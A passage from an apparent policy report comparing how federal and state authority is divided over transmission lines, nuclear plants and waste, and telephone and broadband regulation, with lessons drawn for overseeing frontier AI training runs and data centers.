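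Congress amended the statute in 2021 to let FERC act after a state refusal too. The Department of Energy published ten possible corridors in May 2024 and cut the list to three that December. In August 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped all three. The reasons given in the department's *National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process* included public opposition, the loss of federal funding, and that no developer had expressed interest in seeking a FERC permit. The department's press release also described the corridors as a way to advance the previous administration's "Green New Scam agenda", Utility Dive reported. Without a corridor, FERC has nothing to approve, so its power is again out of use.

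Christie (2026), in *Statement of Mark C. Christie*, told a House subcommittee that this arrangement is right. Christie chaired FERC after 17 years as a state regulator in Virginia, where Christie voted for controversial power lines after hearings in school gyms full of opponents. Christie argued that only state regulators know local conditions well enough to decide whether a line, a power plant or a battery is the cheapest option. Christie predicted that if FERC ever overrode a state that had held full hearings, the backlash would make Congress regret having granted the power.

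Nobody can test that prediction, since FERC has never overridden a state. Supporters of a stronger federal role point to interstate gas pipelines, which FERC approves directly. They say that one approval would be faster than several, and that a single state should not be able to block a line its neighbors want. The pipeline comparison is evidence against the view that federal siting is politically impossible. For power lines, however, a developer has to apply to the state first and can appeal to FERC only if the state rejects the application or delays. A utility whose retail rates depend on the same state commission has good reason not to appeal.

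The backstop also required a federal study, consultation with the states, a corridor, a willing developer and a FERC permit, in that order. Each step took months or years, and a change of administration could stop the process at any of them. A similar backstop for AI, in which a federal agency could step in only after a state had failed to act for a year, would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run, which can pass 10^26 FLOP within days on the newest chips.

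### Canada, Germany and Australia

Canada leaves electricity mostly to its provinces. Each controls its own generation, and several own their main utility. Federal regulators oversee lines to the United States, but a line between two provinces is regulated by the provinces unless the federal cabinet designates it for federal review, and for decades no cabinet did. Provinces such as Quebec and Manitoba built much of their transmission to serve American customers rather than other provinces.

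The power station at Churchill Falls in Labrador shows what this arrangement can cost a province. The station can produce about 5,400 megawatts and belongs to a company controlled by Newfoundland and Labrador, but its power can reach large markets only through Quebec. In 1969 the company agreed to sell nearly all of the output to Hydro-Québec, Quebec's state-owned utility, for up to 65 years. The price was about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour and fell to a fifth of a cent in 2016. At that price, selling some 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year brings in about $60 million. Hydro-Québec could resell the power for many times as much.

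Newfoundland tried to get out of the contract through the courts and failed. In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a provincial law reclaiming the station's water rights, because its real aim was to undo contract rights in Quebec. In 2018 the court refused to make Hydro-Québec renegotiate. No federal regulator oversaw the sale, as FERC would have in the United States, but an American seller might not have done much better, since FERC seldom rewrites a contract merely because the seller made a bad bargain. Canada's federal government had a stronger option in the 1960s, before Newfoundland signed. It could have claimed authority over a transmission route across Quebec, but it chose not to. In December 2024 the two provinces agreed in principle to replace the contract at much higher prices.

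Enforcement of Canada's reliability rules is also provincial. Ontario had made NERC's standards mandatory before the 2003 blackout, and other provinces adopted them later under their own laws. The same standard can therefore take effect on different dates and carry different penalties in neighbouring provinces.

Germany moved some authority over high-voltage lines from its states, the Länder, to the federal government. Until 2011, each state approved the stretch of a line on its own territory. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the federal government decided to close Germany's nuclear plants, and the industrial south needed more wind power from the north. Parliament gave responsibility for planning lines between states to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has also approved the exact routes of the main lines since 2013.

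Formal coordination improved because one authority now plans a route from end to end, but construction remained slow. The largest project, SuedLink, is to carry 4 gigawatts over about 700 kilometers from the northern coast to Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. It was originally due in 2022, but by 2025 its builders were aiming for the end of 2028. Bavaria could no longer approve or reject its section of the line, but it still had influence in Berlin because its governing party belonged to the ruling coalition. In 2015 the coalition agreed to put most of the line underground, and planners had to start again. When lines are full, grid operators pay northern wind farms to shut down and southern plants to start up. These measures cost about €3 billion in 2023.

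Germany still divides the enforcement of network prices between the federal regulator, which controls large operators, and the Länder, which oversee small operators that stay within their borders. Several Länder have handed their share to the federal regulator by agreement rather than employ their own specialists, so staffing needs can shift work to the federal level without a constitutional change.

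Australia's states adopted a common electricity law while keeping their legal power. The constitution gives the federal parliament no specific power over electricity. In 1996 South Australia's parliament passed a National Electricity Law, and the other states joining the eastern market passed acts applying it as their own law. A sale from New South Wales to Victoria therefore falls under the same law at both ends, which avoids the Attleboro problem without a federal takeover. Western Australia and the Northern Territory, which are not connected to the eastern grid, stayed outside the market.

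Since 2005 the Australian Energy Market Commission has made the rules, and the Australian Energy Regulator, a federal body, has enforced them. The Australian Energy Market Operator has run the market and the grid since 2009. It is the nearest working model for the joint state standards body that Lenhart proposed for AI, except that Australia's states also gave it enforcement powers.

In September 2016 storms brought down transmission lines in South Australia, and the whole state lost power. Several wind farms had cut their output abruptly because of protective settings that the market operator did not know about. The regulator took four wind farm operators to court in 2019 and won penalties against them, the largest A$3.5 million. Enforcement worked, though slowly, and it showed that the market operator had been running the grid without knowing how some generators would behave in an emergency.

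Separate bodies and the need for agreement among state ministers also slow rule changes. In December 2015 a Queensland zinc refiner asked the rule-making commission to settle market prices every five minutes instead of every thirty, to make it harder for generators to profit from brief price spikes. The commission agreed in 2017, and the change took effect in October 2021. States have also lost patience over transmission. In 2020 Victoria gave its energy minister power to bypass the national test for new lines, and New South Wales created its own process for building them. Both stayed in the national market.

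## The nuclear siting record

Congress divided electricity regulation by type of sale and nuclear regulation by purpose. The federal government protects the public from radiation, while the states decide whether they need a plant, what customers pay for its power and how to use the land. Courts can therefore uphold or strike down a state law based on the legislature's reasons for passing it. States have lost most of the court cases about safety, but they have stopped several nuclear projects that the federal government had approved.

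### How Congress drew the line

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1974 Congress moved licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). States kept their usual authority over the generation and sale of electricity.

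In 1959 Congress added a section that allowed the commission to hand over to states, by agreement, the regulation of radioactive materials in amounts too small to start a chain reaction, such as the isotopes hospitals use. Reactors had to stay under federal control. Congress also declared that the section did not affect state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

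The committee behind the bill said the danger from isotopes was "local and limited", much like that from the X-ray machines that states already regulated. It considered reactors more dangerous, and it wanted each material regulated by either the federal government or a state, "but not by both". Congress never expressly barred states in the act from setting their own radiation limits for reactors. The committee's counsel suggested such a ban at the 1959 hearings, but the commission's lawyer replied that it was practically impossible to define in advance where preemption began and ended, and that the courts could settle the details. Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, concluded that amendments meant to clarify the boundary between federal and state authority had left it unclear.

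### Minnesota's stricter limits

The first big test came in 1969, when Minnesota's pollution agency gave the Northern States Power Company a waste permit for a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi. The permit's limits on radioactive discharges were much tighter than the federal ones. The company could have complied with both sets of limits, but it sued. In *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled for the company by two votes to one.

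Chief Judge Matthes argued that if the states already had the authority, Congress would not have needed to let the commission hand it over to them by agreement. He also worried that states might be "so overprotective" that they would stunt an industry Congress wanted to encourage. Judge Van Oosterhout, dissenting, thought the federal limits were a minimum, because Congress knew how to displace state law expressly, had considered doing so, and had not. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without writing an opinion, so the federal radiation limits for reactors became a maximum as well as a minimum.

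A federal monopoly on safety makes more sense if the federal regulator has skills that states lack. Fu and Phillips-Robins treat nuclear power as a clear example. The NRC keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear plant, and few state agencies could match that. But Fu and Phillips-Robins also report a common criticism that the NRC has held back new technology more than safety requires, which Matthes had feared the states would do.

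### Stopping a plant for economic reasons

California found a way around the ruling. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the country had nowhere to dispose of it permanently. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a method of permanent disposal. Two utilities challenged the ban, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

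Justice White rejected California's broadest argument, that a state could ban new plants until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. He held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety. But a California legislative committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic". If a plant's storage pool filled up and there was nowhere to send the fuel, the plant might have to close, and its customers would still have to pay for it. The NRC had found it safe to keep licensing reactors, but White pointed out that this did not make them a good investment.

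The utilities argued that economics was a pretext because the ban grew out of a failed ballot measure that was plainly about safety. Justice White declined to search for California's true motive. He wrote that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear power "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons". Justices Blackmun and Stevens would also have let states refuse new plants on safety grounds. No utility has started building a nuclear plant in California since 1976.

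Vermont tried something similar in 2006 and lost in court. Its legislature required the Vermont Yankee plant to get lawmakers' permission to run beyond March 2012, and the NRC then renewed the plant's license for 20 years. Vermont told the courts that it wanted cheaper and more varied sources of power. A federal appeals court rejected that explanation in 2013 because the plant sold its power on an open wholesale market, so Vermont's utilities could already buy cheaper or greener power elsewhere. The judges also found in the legislative record that lawmakers had repeatedly discussed radiation and how to avoid federal preemption.

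California's ban also applied only to plants that had not been built, while Vermont was trying to close one that was running. The rule had also tightened by 2013, because the Supreme Court said in 1990 that federal law also displaces a state law with a "direct and substantial" effect on the safety of a plant's construction or operation, whatever the law's purpose. Entergy, the owner of Vermont Yankee, won its case but closed the plant in December 2014 because cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of power.

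### Damages and mines

State courts can punish unsafe conduct that state agencies cannot regulate. In November 1974, plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash days later. Her estate sued under state law, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that such a large penalty amounted to safety regulation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that when Congress set up a federal scheme for compensating victims of nuclear accidents, it had assumed that injured people could sue under state law. White, again writing for the majority, acknowledged the tension between state damages awards and exclusive federal control of safety. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

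In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the Court considered Virginia's ban on uranium mining, which the state had adopted after the discovery of the country's largest known deposit, near Coles Hill. The NRC regulates uranium only after it leaves the ground, but miners usually process the ore and store the waste beside the mine, and federal law governs both activities. The company argued that Virginia's real aim was to prevent the processing and storage.

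The Court upheld the ban by six votes to three but produced no majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, for three justices, wrote that courts should generally look at what a state regulated, not why. Examining reasons would give legislators an incentive to hide them, as Vermont's had tried to do. Gorsuch also noted that the company's reading would probably leave nobody able to regulate the radiation risks of mining, a gap much like the one *Attleboro* opened in electricity regulation. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed that Virginia could ban mining but did not join the criticism of inquiries into motive. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the dissent. A state that controls an early step can therefore block the federally regulated steps that depend on it, though how far courts will look into its motives remains unsettled.

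### Federal licenses that produced nothing

The Supreme Court's latest nuclear case, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), was about an NRC license that allowed Interim Storage Partners to store up to 5,000 metric tons of spent fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for 40 years. Texas persuaded an appeals court to cancel the license, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. According to Midpage's summary, only the license applicant and those who have successfully intervened in the NRC's proceeding may challenge the result, and Texas had merely submitted comments. The justices did not decide whether the NRC may license private storage away from reactors.

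The company had won, but it said that it would not build "without the consent of the State of Texas", as the Texas Tribune reported in *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage* (2025). In New Mexico, Holtec International had a similar license and the support of a local alliance of two counties, but a 2023 state law barred such storage without the state's consent. The alliance considered letting Holtec look for sites in other states too if Holtec agreed to pay half the legal costs of any suit the alliance brought over the law, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project* (2025). Holtec canceled the project that October. An appeals court had struck down comparable laws in Utah in 2004, so New Mexico might well have lost in court, but nobody tested its law.

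Congress has had no more success by openly overriding a state. In 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a permanent repository. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto using a procedure it had written for the purpose. Nevada refused the project permanent water rights and kept fighting it until Congress stopped funding it. The spent fuel held at power plants has grown from about 8,000 metric tons in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled for California, to about 90,000 now.

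States have sometimes accepted nuclear waste. Since 1999 the federal government has buried waste from nuclear weapons work in salt beds near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Congress limited how much the site could take, and New Mexico issues the permit for the hazardous chemicals mixed with the waste. The state therefore has a continuing say over the site, which Nevada and the opponents of private storage were unlikely to get.

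### Shoreham

A county can sometimes do as much as a state. The Long Island Lighting Company began planning a reactor at Shoreham, New York, in the 1960s and expected to spend less than $100 million. By the mid-1980s it had spent several billion dollars, and the plant was essentially finished.

After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC began requiring an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each reactor, normally with state and local governments taking part. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely, because Long Island is narrow and its main roads lead toward New York City. The county refused to take part in any plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported its decision.

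The company wrote a plan that relied on its own employees, but a state court ruled that the employees had no authority to do police work such as directing traffic. Federal judges would not force the county to help, but they struck down a county law that made it a crime to rehearse the company's plan, because the law interfered with a federal proceeding.

The federal government changed the rules again in 1987, when the NRC allowed itself to assume that local officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. In 1988 President Reagan authorized federal agencies to fill in for officials who refused to plan. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989, but the company had already agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar in return for a series of rate increases. Shoreham never ran commercially, and Long Island's electricity customers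 paid most of its cost.

The same federal changes did work at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Massachusetts, whose border lies within ten miles of that reactor, also refused to join in emergency planning. The utility wrote a plan for the Massachusetts towns, the NRC accepted it, and the reactor opened in 1990. New Hampshire had cooperated throughout. At Shoreham, the host state was the opponent, and it also set the company's rates and could offer it a financial rescue, which the NRC, as a licensing agency, could not.

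### Low-level waste

Congress tried to make the states share the burden of disposing of less dangerous waste, such as contaminated clothing, filters and laboratory equipment. By 1979 only three sites, in South Carolina, Nevada and Washington state, were accepting such waste from commercial users, and their governors were tired of taking other states' waste. A 1980 law made each state responsible for the waste produced within its borders. States could form regional compacts, share a site and keep out waste from elsewhere.

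No new sites had opened by the 1986 deadline, so Congress extended it and set penalties for states that fell behind. Those states would pay surcharges and eventually lose access to the existing sites. A state that still had no arrangement by 1996 would have to take ownership of its producers' waste and would be liable for any harm the delay caused the producers.

New York chose possible sites in two rural counties, met furious local protests and sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the financial pressure and the loss of access but struck down the ownership requirement, 6–3. Justice O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not order a state to take ownership of private waste or order its legislature to regulate, so it could not make the state choose between the two.

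O'Connor also argued that if Congress makes a state choose a dump site, voters will punish state officials for a decision that federal politicians made. Justice White answered in dissent that the states had negotiated the law themselves and asked Congress to pass it. New York had gained years of access to other states' sites under that bargain. O'Connor replied that state officials cannot consent to such an arrangement, because the constitutional limit on federal power protects citizens rather than state governments.

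The compacts produced very little even before the ruling. By 1999 states had spent nearly $600 million looking for sites without opening one, according to Congress's auditors. Nebraska, chosen by its compact to host a site, refused the license in 1998. A federal judge found that the state had acted in bad faith, and Nebraska settled for $141 million. When South Carolina closed its site to most of the country in 2008, producers in 36 states had nowhere to send their more radioactive low-level waste. The only new site built under the compact system opened in Andrews County, Texas, in 2012, under a state license. Texas refused to accept the spent fuel that Interim Storage Partners planned to store on adjacent land under a federal license.

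### The Agreement States

The 1959 handover provision has worked much better than the waste compacts. A state that signs an agreement with the NRC, known as an Agreement State, licenses and inspects most users of radioactive materials within its borders, including hospitals, universities and companies that X-ray pipe welds. Indiana became the 41st when its agreement took effect on September 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). Before Indiana joined, states oversaw 14,916 licenses and the NRC oversaw 1,824, according to NRC figures from March 2026.

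The NRC keeps authority over reactors even when a state takes over licenses for radioactive materials. Under its 2025 agreement with the NRC, Connecticut took over 104 licenses but not the two working reactors at Millstone (Nuclear News, *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material*, 2025). The NRC also keeps control over imports and exports, and a state's rules must be compatible with federal ones. In September 2026, Indiana was taking over its licenses while the NRC was rewriting the radiation rules underlying them (Cassel, *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement*, 2026).

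About every four years, a team of federal and state employees reviews each state's staffing, licensing, inspections and response to incidents. In fiscal 2025, 21 of the 57 people on these teams came from Agreement States, according to the Organization of Agreement States. A board of senior NRC managers then decides whether the state's program adequately protects the public and is compatible with the federal one.

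Most state programs pass their NRC reviews. The usual weaknesses are vacancies, untrained staff, overdue inspections and late adoption of new federal rules. At an NRC meeting, one speaker said many states could not afford to send their staff to training courses. The NRC responds to poor results with closer monitoring, and in 2013 it put Georgia's program on probation. It can take back a state's authority but has never done so against a state's will. Idaho gave up its program voluntarily in 1991, and the NRC resumed the work there.

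A state can run such a program with few people. Indiana plans to oversee 213 licenses with the equivalent of four full-time specialists, according to PolicyRisk's *Indiana Seeks NRC Authority Over Nuclear Materials Safety*. This is possible because the NRC and the other states provide much of the expertise, and because a badly run hospital laboratory endangers mainly the people in and around it.

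### Germany and Switzerland

Germany delegated more than the United States did by having its states, the Länder, license reactors. They act on behalf of the federal government, which can give them binding instructions. In the 1980s North Rhine-Westphalia, governed by the Social Democrats, delayed the final permits for an experimental reactor at Kalkar. In 1988 the federal environment minister, a Christian Democrat, ordered the state to drop a new round of safety studies.

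The state went to the Federal Constitutional Court and lost. In its 1990 Kalkar ruling, the court held that the federal government may take over the decision at any time, while the state still signs the documents and answers for them in court. The state must obey even an instruction it considers unlawful, although the federal government must make its instructions clear and normally has to hear the state first. The federal government still abandoned the Kalkar reactor in 1991, after the country had spent about 7 billion marks on it.

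In 2011 Germany's federal and state governments agreed to suspend operations at the country's oldest reactors, but later disputed who was responsible. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government decided on the suspension days after the Fukushima accident and wrote to the states (Länder), setting out legal grounds. Hesse then ordered the utility RWE to shut its Biblis plant for three months. RWE obeyed and sued. The courts found the order unlawful, partly because Hesse had not given the company a hearing beforehand. When RWE claimed €235 million, Hesse said it had carried out a federal decision, and the federal government replied that Hesse had issued the order and was responsible for it. They could not agree on whether the letter from Berlin had been an instruction.

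In Switzerland, a canton blocked a nuclear waste repository. The national waste cooperative wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste under the Wellenberg, a mountain in Nidwalden. Cantons control the use of the ground beneath them, so the project needed Nidwalden's permission as well as federal approval. The canton's voters refused in 1995, and in 2002 they also refused a smaller request for an exploratory tunnel.

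The Swiss parliament removed the cantonal veto in the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003. The host canton takes part in the preparations but cannot refuse. The federal government grants the main license, parliament must approve it, and citizens can then force a national vote. Nevada never got a public vote on Yucca Mountain. In 2022 Nagra, the Swiss waste cooperative, chose Nördlich Lägern, near the German border north of Zurich, for all the country's nuclear waste. It applied for the license in 2024 and does not expect to bury waste before about 2050.

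### Which lessons carry over to compute

Of the powers states have used over nuclear plants, control of land, water and electricity rates carries over best to AI. A data center needs all three, and a host state determined to stop one probably can, whatever license the developer holds. But this would seldom stop the developer's work, because a frontier developer sells to customers everywhere and can rent computers in another state. The Shoreham nuclear plant, by contrast, was meant to serve Long Island, and nobody built it elsewhere after New York stopped it. A state can protect its residents from a data center but not from a model trained in another state.

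Congress could easily copy this division by purpose, reserving AI safety to a federal agency and leaving the states everything else. States could still limit data centers to protect electricity customers or water supplies, and legislators whose real concern was AI would justify limits on those grounds. Stricter state safety rules for developers would be preempted, as Minnesota's discharge limits were. Congress has not created an AI regulator with a licensing system comparable to the NRC's, so the reasoning in the Minnesota case does not yet apply to state AI laws.

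Licensing each reactor suits machines that take many years to plan and build and then stay in one place for decades, but a developer can finish a large training run in days or weeks. Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a developer ordered to stop in Texas could resume from the latest copy on similar chips in Ohio or abroad. An order that covers only the building would only delay the run. Ending it would require an order that binds the developer wherever it computes, which takes at least federal authority.

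The NRC gave Suffolk County its leverage by making a license depend on local cooperation in emergency planning. A federal AI law that required a county-approved emergency plan for every frontier data center would create the same local veto, probably by accident.

Congress cannot give states binding instructions, as Germany's federal government can, so the nearest substitute is an agreement like the NRC's, which a state can decline. The test the committee used in 1959 would also work for compute. State inspectors could count chips, check physical security and examine generators, since those jobs are local and need only a few trained people. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release is like licensing a reactor, though the harm could reach much farther from the site.

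## The telecommunications record

Congress divided authority over telephone service by geography. The federal government regulates calls that cross a state border, and the states regulate the rest. But people make both kinds of call on the same telephone, over the same wires. Disputes over that shared equipment produced the main American rules on when a federal agency can override state law.

### One network, two regulators

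The Communications Act of 1934 gave the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authority over interstate and foreign communication but denied it jurisdiction over communication within a state. Congress included this limit because state commissions did not want a federal telephone regulator to raise rates within their states, as the federal railroad regulator had done in Texas. Railroads had charged 56 cents per hundred pounds to carry wagons 42 miles from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Marshall, Texas, but only 36.8 cents to carry them 148 miles from Dallas to Marshall. In 1914 the Supreme Court let the railroad regulator correct this by ordering higher rates on trips within Texas.

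Regulators divide the cost of shared equipment between local and long-distance calls by estimating how much of it each uses, a process called separations. If a switch costs $1 million and three-quarters of its use is local, the phone company recovers $750,000 through local rates and $250,000 through long-distance rates. States cannot choose their own percentages. When Hawaii's commission did not follow the FCC's division of one company's costs, a federal court ordered a change in the local rates, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice.

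Federal and state regulators disagreed over depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. In 1980 and 1981 the FCC adopted new methods meant to match the charges more closely to how long equipment lasted. It first told state commissions that they could keep their own methods, but in 1983 it ordered them to adopt the federal ones. Phone companies said that slow state schedules had left them with as much as $26 billion in unrecovered costs.

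Suppose the switch lasts 10 years, as the FCC expects, while the state assumes 20. Each year the company recovers a tenth of the FCC's share, or $25,000, and a twentieth of the state's share, or $37,500. After 10 years, when it must replace the switch, it has recovered $625,000 and still has $375,000 to recover.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for the states by five votes to two. The FCC had argued that slow depreciation frustrated its policy of encouraging competition. Justice Brennan answered that "an agency may not confer power upon itself." It can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, he wrote, and Congress had denied the FCC this authority. Although the regulators shared a network, each could depreciate its own share of the switch in its own way once separations had divided the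 cost.

Brennan contrasted this with a dispute over telephones in the 1970s. The FCC had allowed customers to connect their own phones, and North Carolina's regulators wanted to forbid this unless the customer used the phone only for interstate calls. Almost nobody kept a phone only for interstate calls, so the state rule would have canceled the federal one. Appeals courts let the FCC override the state.

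Two regulators can split a sum of money by percentage, but they can't split a yes-or-no decision about one object. A developer could file separate reports on the same frontier training run with California and New York, but a stop order is more like a yes-or-no decision about a telephone, because nobody can halt only California's share of a run.

### Federal rules, state arbitrators

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ended the local telephone monopolies that states had granted. Established phone companies had to share their networks with newcomers at regulated prices. The established company and the newcomer negotiate first, and if they fail to agree, the state commission arbitrates under federal standards. If a state opts out, the FCC arbitrates instead, as Judge Bowman of a federal appeals court explained in a later case.

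Six months after the act passed, the FCC ordered state commissions to base prices on what an efficient modern network would cost, not on what the company had spent on its existing one. State commissions and the established companies sued. An appeals court ruled for them and described the 1934 limit on the FCC as a fence that was "hog tight, horse high, and bull strong".

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), by five votes to three on this point. Justice Scalia reasoned that the 1934 act already let the FCC make rules to carry out its provisions, and that this power covered the new provisions because Congress had added them to that act. States would still set prices by applying the FCC's method to each company's circumstances. Scalia called a federal program run by 50 independent state agencies "surpassing strange", and thought this was a reason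 to expect federal rules to guide them. The 1934 limit still protected the states on any subject Congress had not covered in 1996.

The division of work lasted, but it was slow. Courts rejected three versions of the FCC's list of network parts that companies had to share before a fourth survived in 2006. In 2001 the FCC took over arbitrations that Virginia's commission had declined to conduct under the federal act. Congress had given the states nine months to finish such cases, but FCC staff took until August 2003 to set the prices. A federal agency that promises to step in when a state declines to act needs staff ready to do the work.

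### Cell towers

Mobile phone companies needed thousands of antenna sites in the 1990s, and many towns resisted. In 1996, Congress left zoning decisions with state and local governments but set limits on those decisions. A town may not discriminate unreasonably between competing carriers or effectively prohibit mobile service. It must act within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. It may not refuse an antenna because of the environmental effects of its radio waves if the antenna meets FCC limits. A carrier that is refused has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly.

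Congress did not define a reasonable time for towns to act on antenna and tower applications. By the industry's count, about 760 of some 3,300 pending applications had waited more than a year when the FCC took up the problem. In 2009 the FCC set deadlines of 90 days for adding an antenna to an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. A town that missed a deadline would have to justify the delay in court.

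The city of Arlington, Texas, argued that Congress had not authorized the FCC to set these deadlines. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC in 2013, by six votes to three, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even when the question was the extent of the agency's own power. The Court abandoned that practice in 2024. An agency that wanted to set similar deadlines for data center permits would now need clearer authority from Congress.

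Congress tightened the rules in 2012 by requiring towns to approve new equipment that does not substantially change the size of an existing tower. Under the FCC's rules, an application counts as granted if the town has not acted in 60 days. In 2018 the FCC set shorter deadlines for decisions on small 5G antennas and limited what cities could charge carriers to use city-owned poles. A federal appeals court upheld most of that order in 2020.

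The industry counted about 30,000 cell sites at the end of 1996 and more than 430,000 at the end of 2023. Demand for mobile phones would have produced many of them under any rules. The federal backstop for transmission lines has produced no lines, probably in part because developers must wait for a federal corridor and permit, while a carrier can go to court as soon as a town refuses. Data centers may be harder to place than antennas because people who object to a cell tower usually want a phone signal, but a data center's neighbors may get nothing from it except tax revenue.

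### Net neutrality

The 1996 act also distinguished two kinds of service. A telecommunications service carries a customer's information without changing it, as a phone line does, and the FCC can regulate its provider as a common carrier, which must serve the public on fair terms. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve information, and the FCC has much less power over it. Congress did not specify which kind broadband internet was.

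The classification mattered because of net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block or slow lawful websites or give faster service to those that pay. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and imposed net neutrality rules. In 2018, under President Trump, it reclassified broadband as an information service and repealed most of those rules. It also barred states from imposing any rule it had repealed or any rule stricter than its own.

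In a single order, the FCC gave up its authority over broadband companies and tried to use that authority to ban state broadband rules. In *Mozilla Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the FCC could reclassify broadband but could not impose the blanket ban on state rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019), the majority reasoned that an agency's power to preempt must come from either an express grant by Congress or regulatory authority that Congress gave it, and that the FCC had neither.

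Judge Williams dissented on this point, arguing that the majority had told the FCC that it could free broadband from regulation but "just can't give its decision any effect in the real world". The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reported that he expected the strictest state rules to prevail everywhere.

The FCC had not worked out other effects of giving up its authority. Public safety officials had warned that broadband companies might slow emergency communications. After the order, Verizon slowed the data service of Santa Clara County firefighters during a California wildfire, apparently by accident. The *Mozilla* judges did not count the incident as evidence because it came too late, but they found that the FCC had ignored public safety. They sent that issue back to the agency, along with the rules for attaching cables to utility poles and a subsidy for poor households, both of which depended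 by statute on the classification that the FCC had abandoned.

California had already passed its own law in 2018, closely following the repealed federal rules. Broadband trade associations asked the courts to block it, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) explained, so the associations could have continued the case, but they dropped it that May.

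Judge Williams was partly right about the strictest state. California's law also banned some plans that let a website pay to keep its traffic from counting against customers' data allowances. AT&T ended its version of these plans across the country in 2021, saying that the internet does not recognize state borders. But states with net neutrality laws mostly borrowed from the same federal text, so companies did not face 50 conflicting standards.

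New York went further than the old federal rules. In 2021 it ordered broadband companies to offer low-income households service for $15 or $20 a month, depending on speed. A trial court blocked the law, but an appeals court allowed it in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024). The day before that ruling, the FCC, under President Biden, had voted to classify broadband as a telecommunications service again but chose not to regulate prices. The 1996 act bars states from imposing a duty that the FCC has the power to impose but declines to. New York's law was therefore probably unlawful under the new federal order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds N.Y. Law Setting Retail Internet Rates* pointed out.

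The broadband companies had the federal order thrown out in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The Sixth Circuit, which no longer had to defer to the FCC, decided that broadband was an information service, so the FCC could not impose net neutrality through its common carrier powers. The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and supporters of the rules decided in August not to ask the Supreme Court to revive them, according to Law360. The ruling also took away the companies' best argument against New York's price limit. The state began enforcing the limit in January 2025, and AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service there.

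### When an agency can override a state

An agency that has no power to regulate a subject generally has no power to stop states from regulating it. Courts applied this rule in *Louisiana*, where Congress had denied the FCC authority over local rates, and in *Mozilla*, where the FCC had concluded that it had no such authority over broadband.

Congress can make exceptions. The 1996 act lets the FCC strike down state rules that keep companies out of the telephone business, as the Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* describes. Congress can also preempt state law itself without appointing a regulator, as it did with airline prices.

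An agency with authority can sometimes preempt state law by choosing not to regulate. The FCC could have displaced New York's price limit this way, and the airbag claim failed in 2000 for the same reason. Conflict preemption also still applies. In 2018 the FCC kept a rule requiring broadband companies to disclose their practices, and a state law that prevented those disclosures would fail. Preemption also applied in the North Carolina telephone dispute, because the FCC had power over interstate use and nobody could separate it from local use.

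Courts disagree on the rule. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from Arkansas to North Dakota, held that Minnesota could not regulate a cable company's internet-based phone service. It classed the phone service as an information service and held that the federal policy of not regulating such services was enough to displace state law. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2019, three weeks after *Mozilla*, although Justices Thomas and Gorsuch doubted its reasoning. A company challenging a state law in the Eighth Circuit would have a better chance than one in California.

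It is safest to assume that a federal agency needs a statute before it can override state AI laws. That is the main obstacle to President Trump's December 2025 order, which asks the FCC to consider a standard that would override them.

### Robocalls

By 1991 more than half the states had restricted telemarketing, but callers could avoid the restrictions by operating from another state. Congress passed a law restricting recorded sales calls but left states free to set stricter rules for calls within their borders. State attorneys general can enforce the federal law in federal court and seek $500 a call, or up to three times that for deliberate violations. They must notify the FCC, which can join the case.

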